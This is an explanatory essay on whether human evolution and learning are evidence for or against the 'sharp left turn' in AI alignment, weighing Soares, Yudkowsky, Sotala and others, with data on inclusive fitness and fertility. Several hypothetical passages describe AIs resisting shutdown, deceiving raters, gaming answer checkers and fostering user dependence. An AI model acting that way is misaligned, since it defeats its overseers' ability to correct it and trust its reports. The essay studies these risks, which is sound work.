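# Whether human value formation and evolution are evidence for aligning general optimisers

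## What is the sharp left turn, and how do humans enter the argument?

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical transition in which an AI's abilities generalise to many new domains but its intended values do not. The name comes from *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. "Alignment" in the title means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

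Soares takes his main evidence from humans. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for reproductive success, but the minds it produced care about food, love, music and much else, and hardly ever about reproductive success as such. Other researchers find the human case encouraging. People are general optimisers, meaning agents that can find effective means to their ends across many domains, including ones that did not shape them, yet they regularly come to care about specific things, such as their own children.

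### The argument of 2022

Soares's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. At some point a team trains an AI that performs well very far outside its training. It masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, to a degree that endangers the whole world.
2. The AI probably needs no special training for its most skilled feats. Humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.
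3. Abilities spread like this because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. Soares pictures an "attractor well", a hollow into which learning systems slide from many starting points.
4. The well has a free parameter, namely what the system is trying to achieve. Nothing comparable pulls that towards the developers' wishes.
5. When abilities leap, then, the good behaviour that developers saw in training turns out to be shallow. Greater ability also works against earlier restraints, since an agent with almost any aim does better if nobody shuts it down.
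6. The developers can no longer direct the AI, unless they have found a way to keep it aligned through the transition or to align it afterwards.

Soares illustrates steps 2 and 5 with human evolution, which he calls the "central analogy". Apes, which could not reason about their genes, ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. Their human descendants can reason about genes, but they kept eating and mating for the old motives and invented condoms. Soares says he is summarising his position more than defending it, and he concedes that human developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee trouble and adjust training.

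Soares distinguishes the sharp left turn from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. Humans outstripped every other animal without being able to rewrite their own brains. He also thinks good behaviour before the turn is little evidence of safety. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that is no reason to expect an enhanced chimpanzee to give up its hunger drive once it understood genetics. Soares admits that people who doubt him now will therefore probably go on doubting until it is too late. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that perhaps AIs passing certain thresholds of ability without such a turn could too.

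Several of these steps can be true without the others. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided the argument into three claims:

- **Abilities generalise far.** An AI does well in domains for which nobody optimised or tuned it. Krakovna and colleagues treat two stronger versions as optional: that abilities in different domains all generalise at the same time, and that they do so in a sudden jump.
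- **Alignment techniques stop working.** Methods that suited earlier systems fail during the transition, because the new system gets its abilities in a new way or reaches a qualitatively higher level.
- **Humans cannot intervene.** Either the change is too fast for anyone to notice, or people notice and make no progress in time.

So a slow change still counts as a left turn if the techniques fail and nobody repairs them. In the human analogy, the Moon landing is relevant to the first claim and contraception to the second. The analogy fits the third less well, because that claim concerns watchful developers, and natural selection had neither foresight nor the means to intervene.

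### Optimisers, rewards and values

The analogy requires distinguishing an agent from the process that shapes it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches through possibilities for those that score well on a criterion represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

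A search process sometimes produces an agent that itself searches for ways to achieve goals of its own. The process is then called the outer optimiser and the agent an inner optimiser. (Hubinger and colleagues write "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer".) For example, a football academy that keeps the boys who score and sends the others home is an outer optimiser, and its criterion is scoring. A boy who plans his runs is an inner optimiser. He may play because he loves scoring or because he wants to please his father, and the academy's records would be the same either way. An optimiser has more optimisation power if it can steer the outcome more strongly towards its criterion, so an academy with a thousand applicants for each place has more than one with three.

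For most current AI, the outer optimiser is gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly adjusts every parameter of a network (the numbers that determine what the network does) in the direction that reduces a measured error. It is similar to a cook tasting a soup, slightly changing the salt, acid and heat together, each in the direction that should improve the taste, and then tasting again.

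Reward is a signal that changes what a learner tends to do. A value is something that an agent cares about and plans for. A girl whose parents praise her for tidying her room may come to value a tidy room or the praise, or she may tidy out of habit and care about neither. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) made this distinction central to thinking about AI. Turner argues that rewarding an agent for picking up litter strengthens whatever routines led it to recognise litter, seek it and put it away. He predicts that such agents will not primarily value the reward signal itself. Critics answer that training could also produce an inner planner that aims at the signal.

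A distribution shift is a change between the situations that shaped an agent and those it now faces, as when someone who learned to drive on dry roads meets ice. The driver lacks the skill to handle ice, but Hubinger and colleagues imagine a case in which an agent keeps its skill and pursues the wrong goal. The agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and in training every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well. In the new mazes, the doors are blue and some other objects are red. The agent that seeks red things still navigates skilfully, but it goes to those objects instead of the door.

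### Inclusive genetic fitness

Writers usually take the criterion of natural selection to be inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how far a heritable trait spreads through its bearer's offspring and through help given to relatives who share it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) explains that Hamilton himself defined it for an individual organism. An animal's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it would raise if its neighbours neither helped nor harmed it, plus the effects of its own behaviour on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by the neighbour's relatedness, *r*. Relatedness is one half between parent and child and one eighth between first cousins.

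From this follows a condition, Hamilton's rule, for when selection favours a costly act of help:

*rb* > *c*

Here *b* is the benefit to the recipient's reproduction and *c* the cost to the helper's.

*Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) reports five adoptions of orphaned pups, all by relatives, among 2,230 litters observed over 19 years in the Yukon. One adopting mother already had four pups, and genetic samples put her relatedness to the orphan at 0.368. The published figures imply that the orphan had about a 0.212 chance of surviving to the next spring in the enlarged litter, so the benefit weighted by relatedness, *rb*, was 0.368 × 0.212, or 0.078. Adding the orphan lowered the survival chance of each of her own four pups by about 0.035. She is related to them by one half, so the weighted loss, *c*, was 4 × 0.035 × 0.5,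 or 0.070, which is 0.008 less than *rb*. Two other mothers, each with three pups and a relatedness of 0.125 to nearby orphans, did not adopt; for them, *rb* was 0.031 and *c* was 0.053.

The agreement is neat but weakly supported. The family tree alone shows only that the first mother's relatedness was at least 0.25, and at that value her sum is negative.

Squirrels do not do this arithmetic. Gorrell and colleagues do not know how a mother judges relatedness, but they suspect that she learned to recognise the orphan's mother while that squirrel was alive. Her behaviour fits the criterion without her needing to represent it in her head.

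Biologists still argue about how much Hamilton's rule explains. Birch notes that its most general form is correct but close to a tautology, because it describes the same evolutionary change twice at different levels of detail. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, adds that nobody can measure the true costs and benefits directly and that the effects of help often do not simply add up. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives a wider family of rules to cover such cases. The dispute matters little for the analogy with AI, which requires only that selection favours traits for their effects on the spread of genes, regardless of what the organisms want.

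### Three human cases

People who cite "humans" as evidence about AI may have any of three things in mind.

The oldest comparison is **evolution shaping the species**, with natural selection as the outer optimiser and each person as an inner one. Hubinger and colleagues offered it only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) describes it as a common argument before attacking it. The argument makes one claim about abilities and another about values. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), summarises and rejects the claim about abilities, which is that a slow outer process built a much faster inner one, whose gains then far exceeded those of the outer process. In the claim about values, the word "humans" is ambiguous. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* separates individual people,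 few of whom devote themselves to spreading their genes, from humanity as a whole, and Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), counts the species as a success.

Another case is **a brain's reward signals shaping one person**. The shaping process is within-lifetime learning, meaning the changes in one brain between birth and death, and the shaped agent is the adult. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), thinks this is the closer parallel to AI. He compares the genome to code written by programmers, childhood to a training run, and evolution to an automated search over a handful of settings. Parents come to love a particular daughter even though their genomes contain no description of her. People also don't simply pursue whatever activates their reward circuits; Byrnes, for example, says he doesn't want to take cocaine.

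A third group of arguments concerns **human values lasting through history**. Human brains 100,000 years ago were much like ours, so the changes since then have mainly been in knowledge, technology and society. Humans made those changes themselves, and so caused their own enormous distribution shift. Byrnes tells a story about a demigod called Ev who designs the first humans to have high genetic fitness, gives them innate drives such as a liking for sweetness, checks that they do well in ancient Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress the hunger she gave them, but also people who still eat when hungry and still mostly want children. Ev takes the place of evolution in the story, but the people she designs still learn within their lifetimes and live through history, so the story is relevant to all three cases.

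The same fact can therefore serve as evidence in different ways. Contraception departs from the criterion of natural selection. For an individual woman, it may serve values she learned, such as a career or a small family she can look after well. Over the centuries, it is an invention that changed what old desires lead to. An argument that begins with one of these and ends with another is no longer about the same question.

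### Four claims that humans might support

The conclusions need the same care. Human evidence might support any of four claims about general optimisers and their values:

| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Possibility | General optimisers can hold particular values |
| Choice | A designer can choose which values |
| Reliability | The process seldom fails |
| Persistence | The values last as ability grows |

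Soares can grant possibility outright, since a free parameter can take any setting. His quarrel is with choice and persistence.

A mother who loves her son can learn chemistry or run a business, and she uses much of that ability for his welfare. One such mother is enough to show that a generally capable mind can work for someone else's good, so further examples would not strengthen that conclusion.

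The million would matter for reliability, which depends on how many parents come to care for their children, how many neglect or abandon them, and in what circumstances. If, hypothetically, 98 parents in 100 cared well for their children, people might reasonably call that reliable for child-rearing and still refuse to board an aircraft with the same record. Even if only 2 in 100 did, that would still show that such care is possible.

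Even if every parent loved their children, it would not follow that anyone could choose which values people develop. To show that, someone would have to name a value in advance, such as loving the neighbours' children as much as one's own, and then arrange an upbringing that produced it.

Testing whether parents' values persist requires following parents, or whole societies of them, as their power grows. A mother has great power over her infant but very little over the relatives, neighbours and courts who might hold her to account, so her devotion today doesn't show what she would do if nobody could check her. Whether a value has persisted also depends on how it is described. Parents who gained control over their fertility have generally had fewer children, and they may love those children as much as their great-grandparents loved theirs. The value may well have lasted if it was caring for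 the children one has, but not if it was having many.

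## Why might values fail to carry over when abilities do?

Humans became more capable without staying aligned with the criterion that shaped their abilities, but this is only one example and could be an accident. Pessimists about AI therefore also argue that an agent has a reason to correct false beliefs, because they keep making it fail at what it attempts. It may have no such reason to correct a wrong goal, because it can pursue that goal successfully.

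### Feedback from the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, the institute Soares now leads, gave the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He uses the phrase "reality hits back" to describe how false beliefs get corrected. A sailor who uses a tide table for the wrong port, for example, will keep running aground until he changes it. Gradient descent corrects a network that predicts badly in much the same way. Because these corrections all come from the same world, they push in roughly the same direction.

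Rocks and tides can expose a sailor's mistakes in navigation, but not whether he should be sailing to Cork instead of Bristol. Yudkowsky argues that an agent could hold endlessly many goals, and that many of them are stable, meaning the agent would still endorse them after reflection. Training removes goals that lead to bad behaviour in training, but not those that produce good behaviour in every situation the trainers tried and bad behaviour elsewhere. For example, searching for red things works in the maze with red doors but can fail in other places. Yudkowsky offers this as the abstract explanation of why our ancestors' abilities eventually extended to Moon landings while their desires stopped tracking reproductive success. He expects the same of any outer optimiser broadly like natural selection or gradient descent.

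One reply is that developers can supply the missing correction by having people rate an AI's answers and training the AI away from the ones they dislike. Developers can also collect more ratings as AIs improve, and use AIs to help produce them.

Yudkowsky thinks human ratings are a less reliable guide for an AI's values than physical results are for its beliefs. Raters make predictable mistakes, so an AI that learns exactly what they will approve of also learns their mistakes. An AI can also earn a high rating by deceiving the rater, but deception doesn't change the result of a physical test. These differences are partly a matter of degree, because developers can check ratings more carefully and cover more situations. The lasting difference is that an agent can keep correcting its beliefs against what it observes after training ends, when it no longer receives ratings.

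In Soares's picture of ability as a well with a free parameter, learning leads capable systems to the same ways of thinking, but not to the same goal. Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, whose staff train AIs in video games to pursue goals described in plain English. The AIs learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*, and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff also train away a habit of assuming that bad situations are unlikely. All of this training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy.

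Then one AI becomes far more capable. It keeps the lesson about bad situations, because seeing trouble coming helps with almost any goal, but not the lesson about accepting removal, because being switched off hinders almost any goal. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept removal with teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555, as a special exception, when asked for 222 + 222. The exception may hold on familiar problems, but he thinks it would very probably break on new ones.

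In the shutdown example, greater ability works against what the developers wanted, so the problem is more than a free parameter. But an agent that had the intended goal would also have a reason to protect it, since it would achieve less of what it wanted if its goal changed. Greater ability may therefore help to preserve whichever goal is in place, good or bad, and most of the danger comes from getting the goal wrong before the agent is able to protect it.

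### Why an agent might repair its mistakes but not its values

A more recent form of the argument starts from the observation that developers never know exactly what their training rewards. Labels contain errors, software has bugs, and AIs find strategies that nobody thought of.

Many training mistakes still leave an AI more capable. Suppose a team wants an AI to memorise weather records but loads the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. The AI will be worse at reciting weather records than the team hoped, but it will know more than it did before. Similarly, an AI that tricks the software checking its answers, instead of solving the problems, has still practised programming and persistence.

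Values may survive training less well than abilities do. A team might hope for an AI with something like human empathy and train it on ten million calculus problems. An empathetic AI might spend a little effort wondering whether all this calculus does anybody any good, or whether its supervisors think well of it. An AI with some stranger goal, which gave it no reason to think about anything but calculus, would waste no effort this way and would score slightly higher. Gradient descent would then favour the stranger goal, even though nobody chose it. In conversation, too, a well-meaning AI would sometimes tell its graders things they did not want to hear, and they might mark it down. On this account, the problem starts during training, before any distribution shift. The calculus thought experiment can't show how much such small disadvantages matter against everything else that training rewards,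 and that question remains open.

After training, an agent can repair its own abilities. Suppose that, by chance, nearly every logarithm in an AI's training data began with the digit 2. The AI learned to calculate logarithms properly, since it had to get the other digits right, but it also acquired a strong habit of writing 2 first. Later, while designing a suspension bridge, it needs the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.699, but it writes 2.699, the logarithm of 500. When it converts back, a load in its calculation comes out ten times too small, and the bridge collapses in a simulated storm. Because the AI wants the bridge to stand, it looks for the fault, finds the habit and ignores it from then on, without any intervention from its trainers.

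Now suppose that the trainers also tried to teach this AI to value being nice, using raters who gave slightly better marks to flattery. The AI came to value seeming nice and, where it could manage it, making people psychologically dependent on it. Later it reviews its own conduct and notices the wish for dependent users. This time no bridge has fallen to show it that something is wrong. The AI may dislike the wish and try to get rid of it, decide that it dislikes niceness instead, or blend the two into a trait that resembles neither. Its choice will depend on what it already values, and its trainers' hopes will affect that choice only if it happens to care about them.

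People treat their inherited traits in much the same way. A surge of adrenaline that helps someone escape a tiger can ruin an exam, so students who want to pass learn to calm themselves. Couples who use contraception feel no similar need to make their desires serve reproductive success again.

An agent repairs faults that get in the way of something it wants, whether those faults are in its beliefs or its values. If the AI wanted above all to value what its trainers had hoped it would value, it would treat its taste for dependent users as it treated the false logarithm. Similarly, a man who cares about fairness and discovers a prejudice in himself may work for years to lose it.

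Pessimists answer that the trainers would first have to instil that wish, accurately and strongly enough to override the AI's other wishes. That is true, but this task is smaller than getting every wish right, because trainers who succeeded at it could tolerate mistakes in many of the others.

A fault that nobody repairs does not necessarily grow. If an AI's wish for dependent users stays as weak as it was in training, it does more harm only if the AI gains new options that let a weak wish have large effects. Vanity that makes a clerk annoying to colleagues can lead a head of state to start a war. The pessimist's argument therefore requires a distribution shift as well as a fault, and an AI that kept learning and inventing on its own might well produce such a shift.

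Some mistaken beliefs are also much quicker to discover than others. A programmer can see within seconds that a program won't run, but a false theory about how a tax affects the birth rate can survive for decades, and an AI adviser could hold it for as long as a human one. Abilities should therefore generalise best where tests are quick and clear, and less well in politics or long-range planning, where an AI would have to excel for the most alarming forecasts to come true.

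### How much of the case rests on evolution?

People who expect abilities to generalise further than values have given at least nine reasons, and only one of them is a claim about human evolution. The argument from evolution therefore matters less to their case than its place in the debate suggests.

| Reason | Does it need evolution? |
|---|---|
| The world corrects beliefs more consistently than training corrects goals | No |
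| A few simple principles explain general intelligence; none explain doing what someone intends | In part, as evidence that such principles exist |
| Every route to great ability leads to much the same design, which can serve any goal | In part, for the same reason |
| The laws of the world are simple, and what people value is not | No |
| Good planners work around obstacles, and correction by humans is an obstacle | No |
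| Human abilities spread far while human desires parted from genetic fitness | Yes |
| Small trained systems have kept their skills and pursued the wrong goal | No, it needs experiments |
| Companies will put more effort into ability, which pays better and has cheaper data | No |
| Present methods are shallow, and nobody will have time to improve them on very capable AIs | No |

"Simple" in the second row means having a short description. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a full account of what makes a joke funny to a particular person would be far longer. If general intelligence is more like the rules of chess, a search that favours short solutions should find it before it finds a faithful copy of human wishes. Yudkowsky cites the Moon landings as a sign that intelligence has such a simple core. Without the human example, the case for a simple core would have to rest on AI systems alone,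 for example on the range of tasks that a single network can learn.

So evolution supports the idea of a simple core, and it is also what Yudkowsky calls the only known case in which an outer optimiser produced general intelligence. This case leads him to the strong conclusion that training hard on an exact, simple criterion does not by itself create an agent that pursues that criterion in new surroundings. One case is enough to show that an agent can fail to do so, but it is much weaker evidence that this will happen again. It should therefore do little to persuade a reader who found the feedback argument unconvincing.

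Most of the replies don't rely on evolution either. One is that an AI with wide knowledge already has some concept of what people want, so training need only direct it towards that concept. Developers spent millions of dollars training GPT-3, an early large language model, but only thousands on further training to make it summarise text, though summarising a report well falls short of caring about its readers. Overseers also have advantages over the AIs they supervise. They can inspect a network's internal workings, test it in invented situations, or judge a debate between two AIs. And if companies work hard at every profitable skill, progress in each may be smooth enough for developers to test their methods on slightly weaker AIs first.

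Optimists also cite the human case to question whether great ability must come with a single-minded goal. Humans are the most capable animals on Earth, yet most of them want many things at once and pursue none of them without limit. If pessimists should not rely heavily on evidence from one species, optimists should not rely heavily on it here either.

### The case that values generalise further than abilities

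Some optimists go further and argue that values should carry over more easily than abilities, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

Mathematicians can usually check a proof much faster than they could have found it, and computer scientists have many formal results of the same kind. The same seems true in everyday life, where almost anyone can tell whether they would like to live in a city without traffic jams, even though hardly anyone could build one. Someone who has no idea how to engineer a plague can still firmly oppose doing so. People's preferences thus extend well beyond their abilities, and an AI that learned those preferences could apply them to feats that no human has managed.

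The AI would not have to learn human values from scratch. People write a lot about what is fair, cruel, kind or embarrassing, so a network that learns to predict human writing also learns these judgements. Language models can already sort ethical from unethical conduct about as well as people can, at least in ordinary cases.

The way developers build AI gives some support to this. They often train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and use its scores to train the main network. The reward model may be just one extra layer on top of a large language model, and it has usually needed far less work from developers than the rest. Caution is also easier for a judge than for an agent. A judge who is unsure about a plan can reject it, but an agent in an uncertain world has to explore, neither too little nor too much.

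Optimists think that human values also develop before abilities. Small children know what they want, even in unfamiliar situations, years before they are good at getting it. They also argue that most of our troubles come from not knowing what we want or failing to get it, and few from mistaking a terrible outcome for a good one.

The small reward model is good evidence that judging takes little compute once a large network has done the learning, and the optimists' argument depends on this. But the reward model mostly judges ordinary answers. A capable agent that searches hard for the highest-scoring answers can find ones that people would hate, a danger that optimists acknowledge.

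Plans for the real world are harder to check than proofs, which weakens the comparison between them. A proof is easy to check because mathematics has strict rules and every step is on the page. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out. People may be excellent judges of outcomes described to them fully and honestly, but to judge a plan they must first predict its outcome, and that takes ability. A very capable AI could predict the outcome itself and then consult what it has learned about human judgement, but whether it would do so depends on its values.

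The evidence from children has a similar gap. Children are confident about their own wishes from an early age, but this does not show that they easily adopt someone else's. A three-year-old in a sweet shop may know what he wants while his father wants something different.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

The two sides disagree less than they may seem to about what future AIs will know. Yudkowsky and Soares expect very capable systems to understand people well, but find little comfort in this. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that losing control is "the default outcome" of building superhuman AI, in the words of AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*.

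The book's main comparison is still with evolution. In one of its examples, recounted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and this produced a liking for sweetness. Sweetness and energy went together until people discovered sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Soares also used the analogy with human evolution when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him why the evident helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give people hope.

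The book's website also discusses what evolution got right. Humans often care about each other, so a hopeful reader might expect AIs to turn out kind as well. *Human Values Are Contingent*, one of the website's supplements, calls kindness a "glorious accident". It suggests that our ancestors needed to predict their rivals and allies, and that the handiest model they had of another person's brain was their own. That may be why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe.

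Another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, argues that gradient descent would probably not repeat the accident. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or some 750 megabytes, which is too little to hold the instructions for a whole brain and a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. Genes that made people into real friends were a simpler way of making them look like good friends, so selection sometimes produced real honesty. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly and can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so the shortcut is less necessary. The human result is unusual even among animals, since male lions, for example, routinely kill other males' cubs.

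This is in tension with *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky expected readers to object that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck" than natural selection, and treated the objection as a rationalisation for ignoring evolution's warning. Three years later, Yudkowsky and Soares describe that bottleneck as the most important known difference between the two processes, and use it to explain why evolution's good results won't recur. The positions can be reconciled if the bad result needs only the general fact that many goals fit the same training, while the good result needed a small genome and tribal life. But then the general fact supports the pessimism, and evolution is mainly an illustration of it. Anyone who cites the differences between the processes to discount human kindness as evidence must at least ask whether they also discount humans' departure from what evolution selected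 for.

The supplement's reply to the argument from human data is more persuasive. An AI can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, and to imitate friendly people without being friendly. So an AI that knows what humans value may or may not share those values, just as a good nurse and a skilled con man may both know exactly what an old widow hopes for.

The pessimists' conclusion follows only if training seldom turns an AI's knowledge of what people want into a motive. They expect gradient descent to settle on some other goal that fits the training, even though the AI already has the concept of what these people want and would earn high ratings by acting on it. They have some reason to expect this, because "do what earns high ratings" scores better than "do what these people want" wherever raters make mistakes. But the two goals differ only in those cases. If mistakes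 are rare, the advantage is small, and the AI's existing concept of what people want might be easier for training to build on.

Optimists must assume that an AI will come to care about what it knows people value, and that it will care about the right concept. It might instead care about what people approve of, or what they would say if asked, rather than what is good for them. In most conversations these coincide, but they differ when the AI can change what people approve of, so it must still care about the right one once it has that power. Trainers can't confirm this by asking the AI what people value, because an AI that only knew the answer would reply in the same way as one that also cared. They need situations in which helping people and pleasing them require different actions, and in which the AI believes that nobody will check.

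## Have humans abandoned what evolution selected for?

For most of history, people who followed their ordinary desires for sex, food and company also tended to leave descendants, so nobody could tell from their behaviour whether they wanted those things or the descendants. Today, a couple with reliable contraception, a good income and a hospital nearby can have sex without children, or can raise more surviving children than their great-grandparents did. Pessimists cite what such couples choose as evidence that humans have abandoned what evolution selected for. Critics reply that this holds people to the wrong standard, and much of the disagreement is about which standard to use.

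### Offers that a fitness maximiser would accept

Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) separates two claims that he thinks his critics confuse. The modest one is that people do not literally aim at inclusive genetic fitness and often sacrifice some of it for other things. The bolder one is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

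Soares supports the modest claim with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace a woman's enjoyment of scenery and paintings with a device that is better at working out where to find safety and food. If her love of art was attracting mates, the device would make up for that too. A woman who wanted only to spread her genes would accept. In another, someone offers to kill a man immediately and use his atoms to build a machine that promotes his genes as effectively as those atoms can. A true fitness maximiser would hardly ever get a better offer, but most men would find it horrible. Soares also asks parents to imagine their children exchanging their biological bodies for silicon ones. The children would no longer have genomes, but he expects their parents would still love them.

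This is convincing as a claim about intentions, and few of Soares's critics deny it. But the thought experiments don't show how large the gap is in practice.

### Births and donations

Demographers usually measure births with the total fertility rate. Our World in Data's *Fertility rate, total* (2024) defines it as the average number of live births women would have if they lived through all their childbearing years at the birth rates of a given period. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world figure at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) says a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its size in the long run without migration. N-IUSSP's *Did you know?* reports from UN data that by 2024, 131 of 237 countries and territories, with 68 per cent of the world's people, had fallen below that level.

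Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue in *The Economics of a Shrinking World* that fertility in the world as a whole is probably now below replacement for the first time. They put the global replacement rate at about 2.20 births per woman, higher than in rich countries because more children die in poor ones, and they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). In the UN's central projection, fertility falls below replacement two decades later and the population reaches about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

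A fitness maximiser who became rich would spend the money on descendants. People in rich countries as a whole don't, since those countries tend to have lower birth rates than poor ones. But Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find the recent decline in birth rates mainly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, so prosperous couples' preference for careers and holidays doesn't fully explain it. They say none of the usual explanations fits this pattern, and they conjecture that modern life makes a third child more of a burden and childlessness easier.

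Neither pattern shows whether a rich man has more children than his poorer neighbour, which is the comparison that matters for selection within a society. The answer might also differ between the sexes, because a high salary can make a man more attractive as a husband, while a woman with a high salary gives up more income if she takes a career break.

People who have few children may still care about their descendants. Commenting on Soares's essay, Shoshannah Tekofsky reports knowing people, mostly women, who make all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. Some lose fertile years waiting for a better partner. Help to relatives also counts under Hamilton's rule, so a childless aunt who supports her nieces may have higher inclusive fitness than her lack of children suggests.

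Rob Bensinger, replying to Tekofsky, proposed a way to tell whether parents want descendants above all or want their children to be happy. Suppose children who grew up poor, with few options, went on to have more children of their own. Parents who cared most about having descendants would be seriously tempted to raise their children that way, while those who wanted their children to be happy would recoil at the idea.

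Sperm donation is harder to explain away. Sperm banks pay men to donate, but men who wanted to maximise their fitness would pay the banks. A few serial donors have fathered hundreds of children. A man who has two children and could have had two hundred more is forgoing a 10,000 per cent increase in offspring. Private donation by overnight courier costs about $125 a time and leads to pregnancy in about one cycle in ten, according to a commenter on Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), an essay that defends the human record on fitness. That is about $1,250 per pregnancy, and the recipient often pays.

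Women have a similar opportunity. Pregnancy limits a woman to about 50 children at most, but she has hundreds of thousands of eggs. Ben Pace, another of Soares's commenters, imagines a world of fitness maximisers in which rich women pay poor women to bear their children by the thousand. No such market exists on anything like that scale.

These figures overstate the opportunities. Martin Randall found that sperm banks accept only 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, and that customers then pass over many of the men accepted. Donors also have to donate regularly and abstain from orgasm in between, which makes it harder to find a partner. Tekofsky adds that a woman who hired dozens of surrogates would face public outrage, and her children might suffer for it.

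Randall is right that sperm donation is still evidence against the idea that people maximise fitness. If men wanted descendants above all, those rejected by sperm banks would offer bribes or look for recipients privately. Most men have never even asked whether a bank would take them. Donation is strong evidence because it lets a man leave descendants without raising them. Few people want that, though a great many want a child to bring up.

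### Fitness as a measurement

Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits, which change with the surroundings, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them, so selection never aimed people at fitness. When factory soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths escaped the birds and became common. When the air cleared, pale moths took over again. Selection favoured the fitter moths both times, but the trait it favoured changed from dark wings to pale ones.

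He works this out for an imaginary breeder who likes pale moths. One gene controls their colour and has two versions, or alleles: B1 for light and B2 for dark. Every moth has two copies of the gene, so moths with one of each allele are in between. The breeder lets all the palest moths breed, along with any others that look light enough to her. Each chosen moth contributes 100 gametes (egg or sperm cells, which carry one copy each).

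| Alleles | Moths | Chosen to breed | B1 gametes | B2 gametes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 | 36 | 36 (all) | 3,600 | 0 |
| B1B2 | 48 | 36 (75%) | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| B2B2 | 16 | 8 (50%) | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

At the start there were 120 copies of B1 among 200, a frequency of 0.6. Among the 8,000 gametes its frequency is 5,400 / 8,000, or 0.675. An allele's fitness here is the number of copies it leaves for each copy there was before:

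B1: 5,400 / 120 = 45

B2: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

If the gametes pair at random, nearly 84 per cent of the next generation will be pale enough to breed, up from 80 per cent, so average fitness rises as well.

The breeder wanted pale moths and never thought about fitness. B1 was fitter because it makes moths pale, and if she had wanted dark moths, B2 would have been fitter by the same arithmetic. For Sotala, the equations are the same if birds do the choosing instead. He thinks complaining that people don't pursue fitness is as odd as complaining that moths don't. It is fairer to ask whether people still want the particular things that selection made their ancestors want, such as sex, children and the safety of those children, and on the whole they do.

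A commenter replied that the arithmetic is the same in both cases but the causation runs in different directions. The breeder could choose a colour by tossing a coin and then favour moths of that colour when breeding, so her choice determines which moths are fit. In a sooty wood, dark wings spread because they help moths survive and reproduce, and they lose that advantage when the soot goes. Survival and reproduction explain every such change in which colour spreads, so they are a better candidate than any colour for what selection favours.

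The commenter is right that fitness does more than record past changes in wild moths, since it predicts which colour will spread next. But fitness could explain every change in colour and still leave no trace in the moths, whose ancestors lived or died by the colour of their wings. Sotala's argument therefore still works as an account of what selection could have put into human heads, namely particular desires. It gives less support to the claim that acting on those desires still has the results it once had.

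### Family size before modern contraception

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky lists contraception among the inventions that, in one sudden burst, broke the link between human desires and reproductive success. Sotala thinks this history is wrong because desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants. A newborn dies unless somebody wants to look after it, and parents who didn't want another child have always had ways of not raising one.

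As evidence, he quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different societies treat children, on the Ache of Paraguay, who killed about a fifth of theirs. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children to a family and left any others in the jungle. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide.

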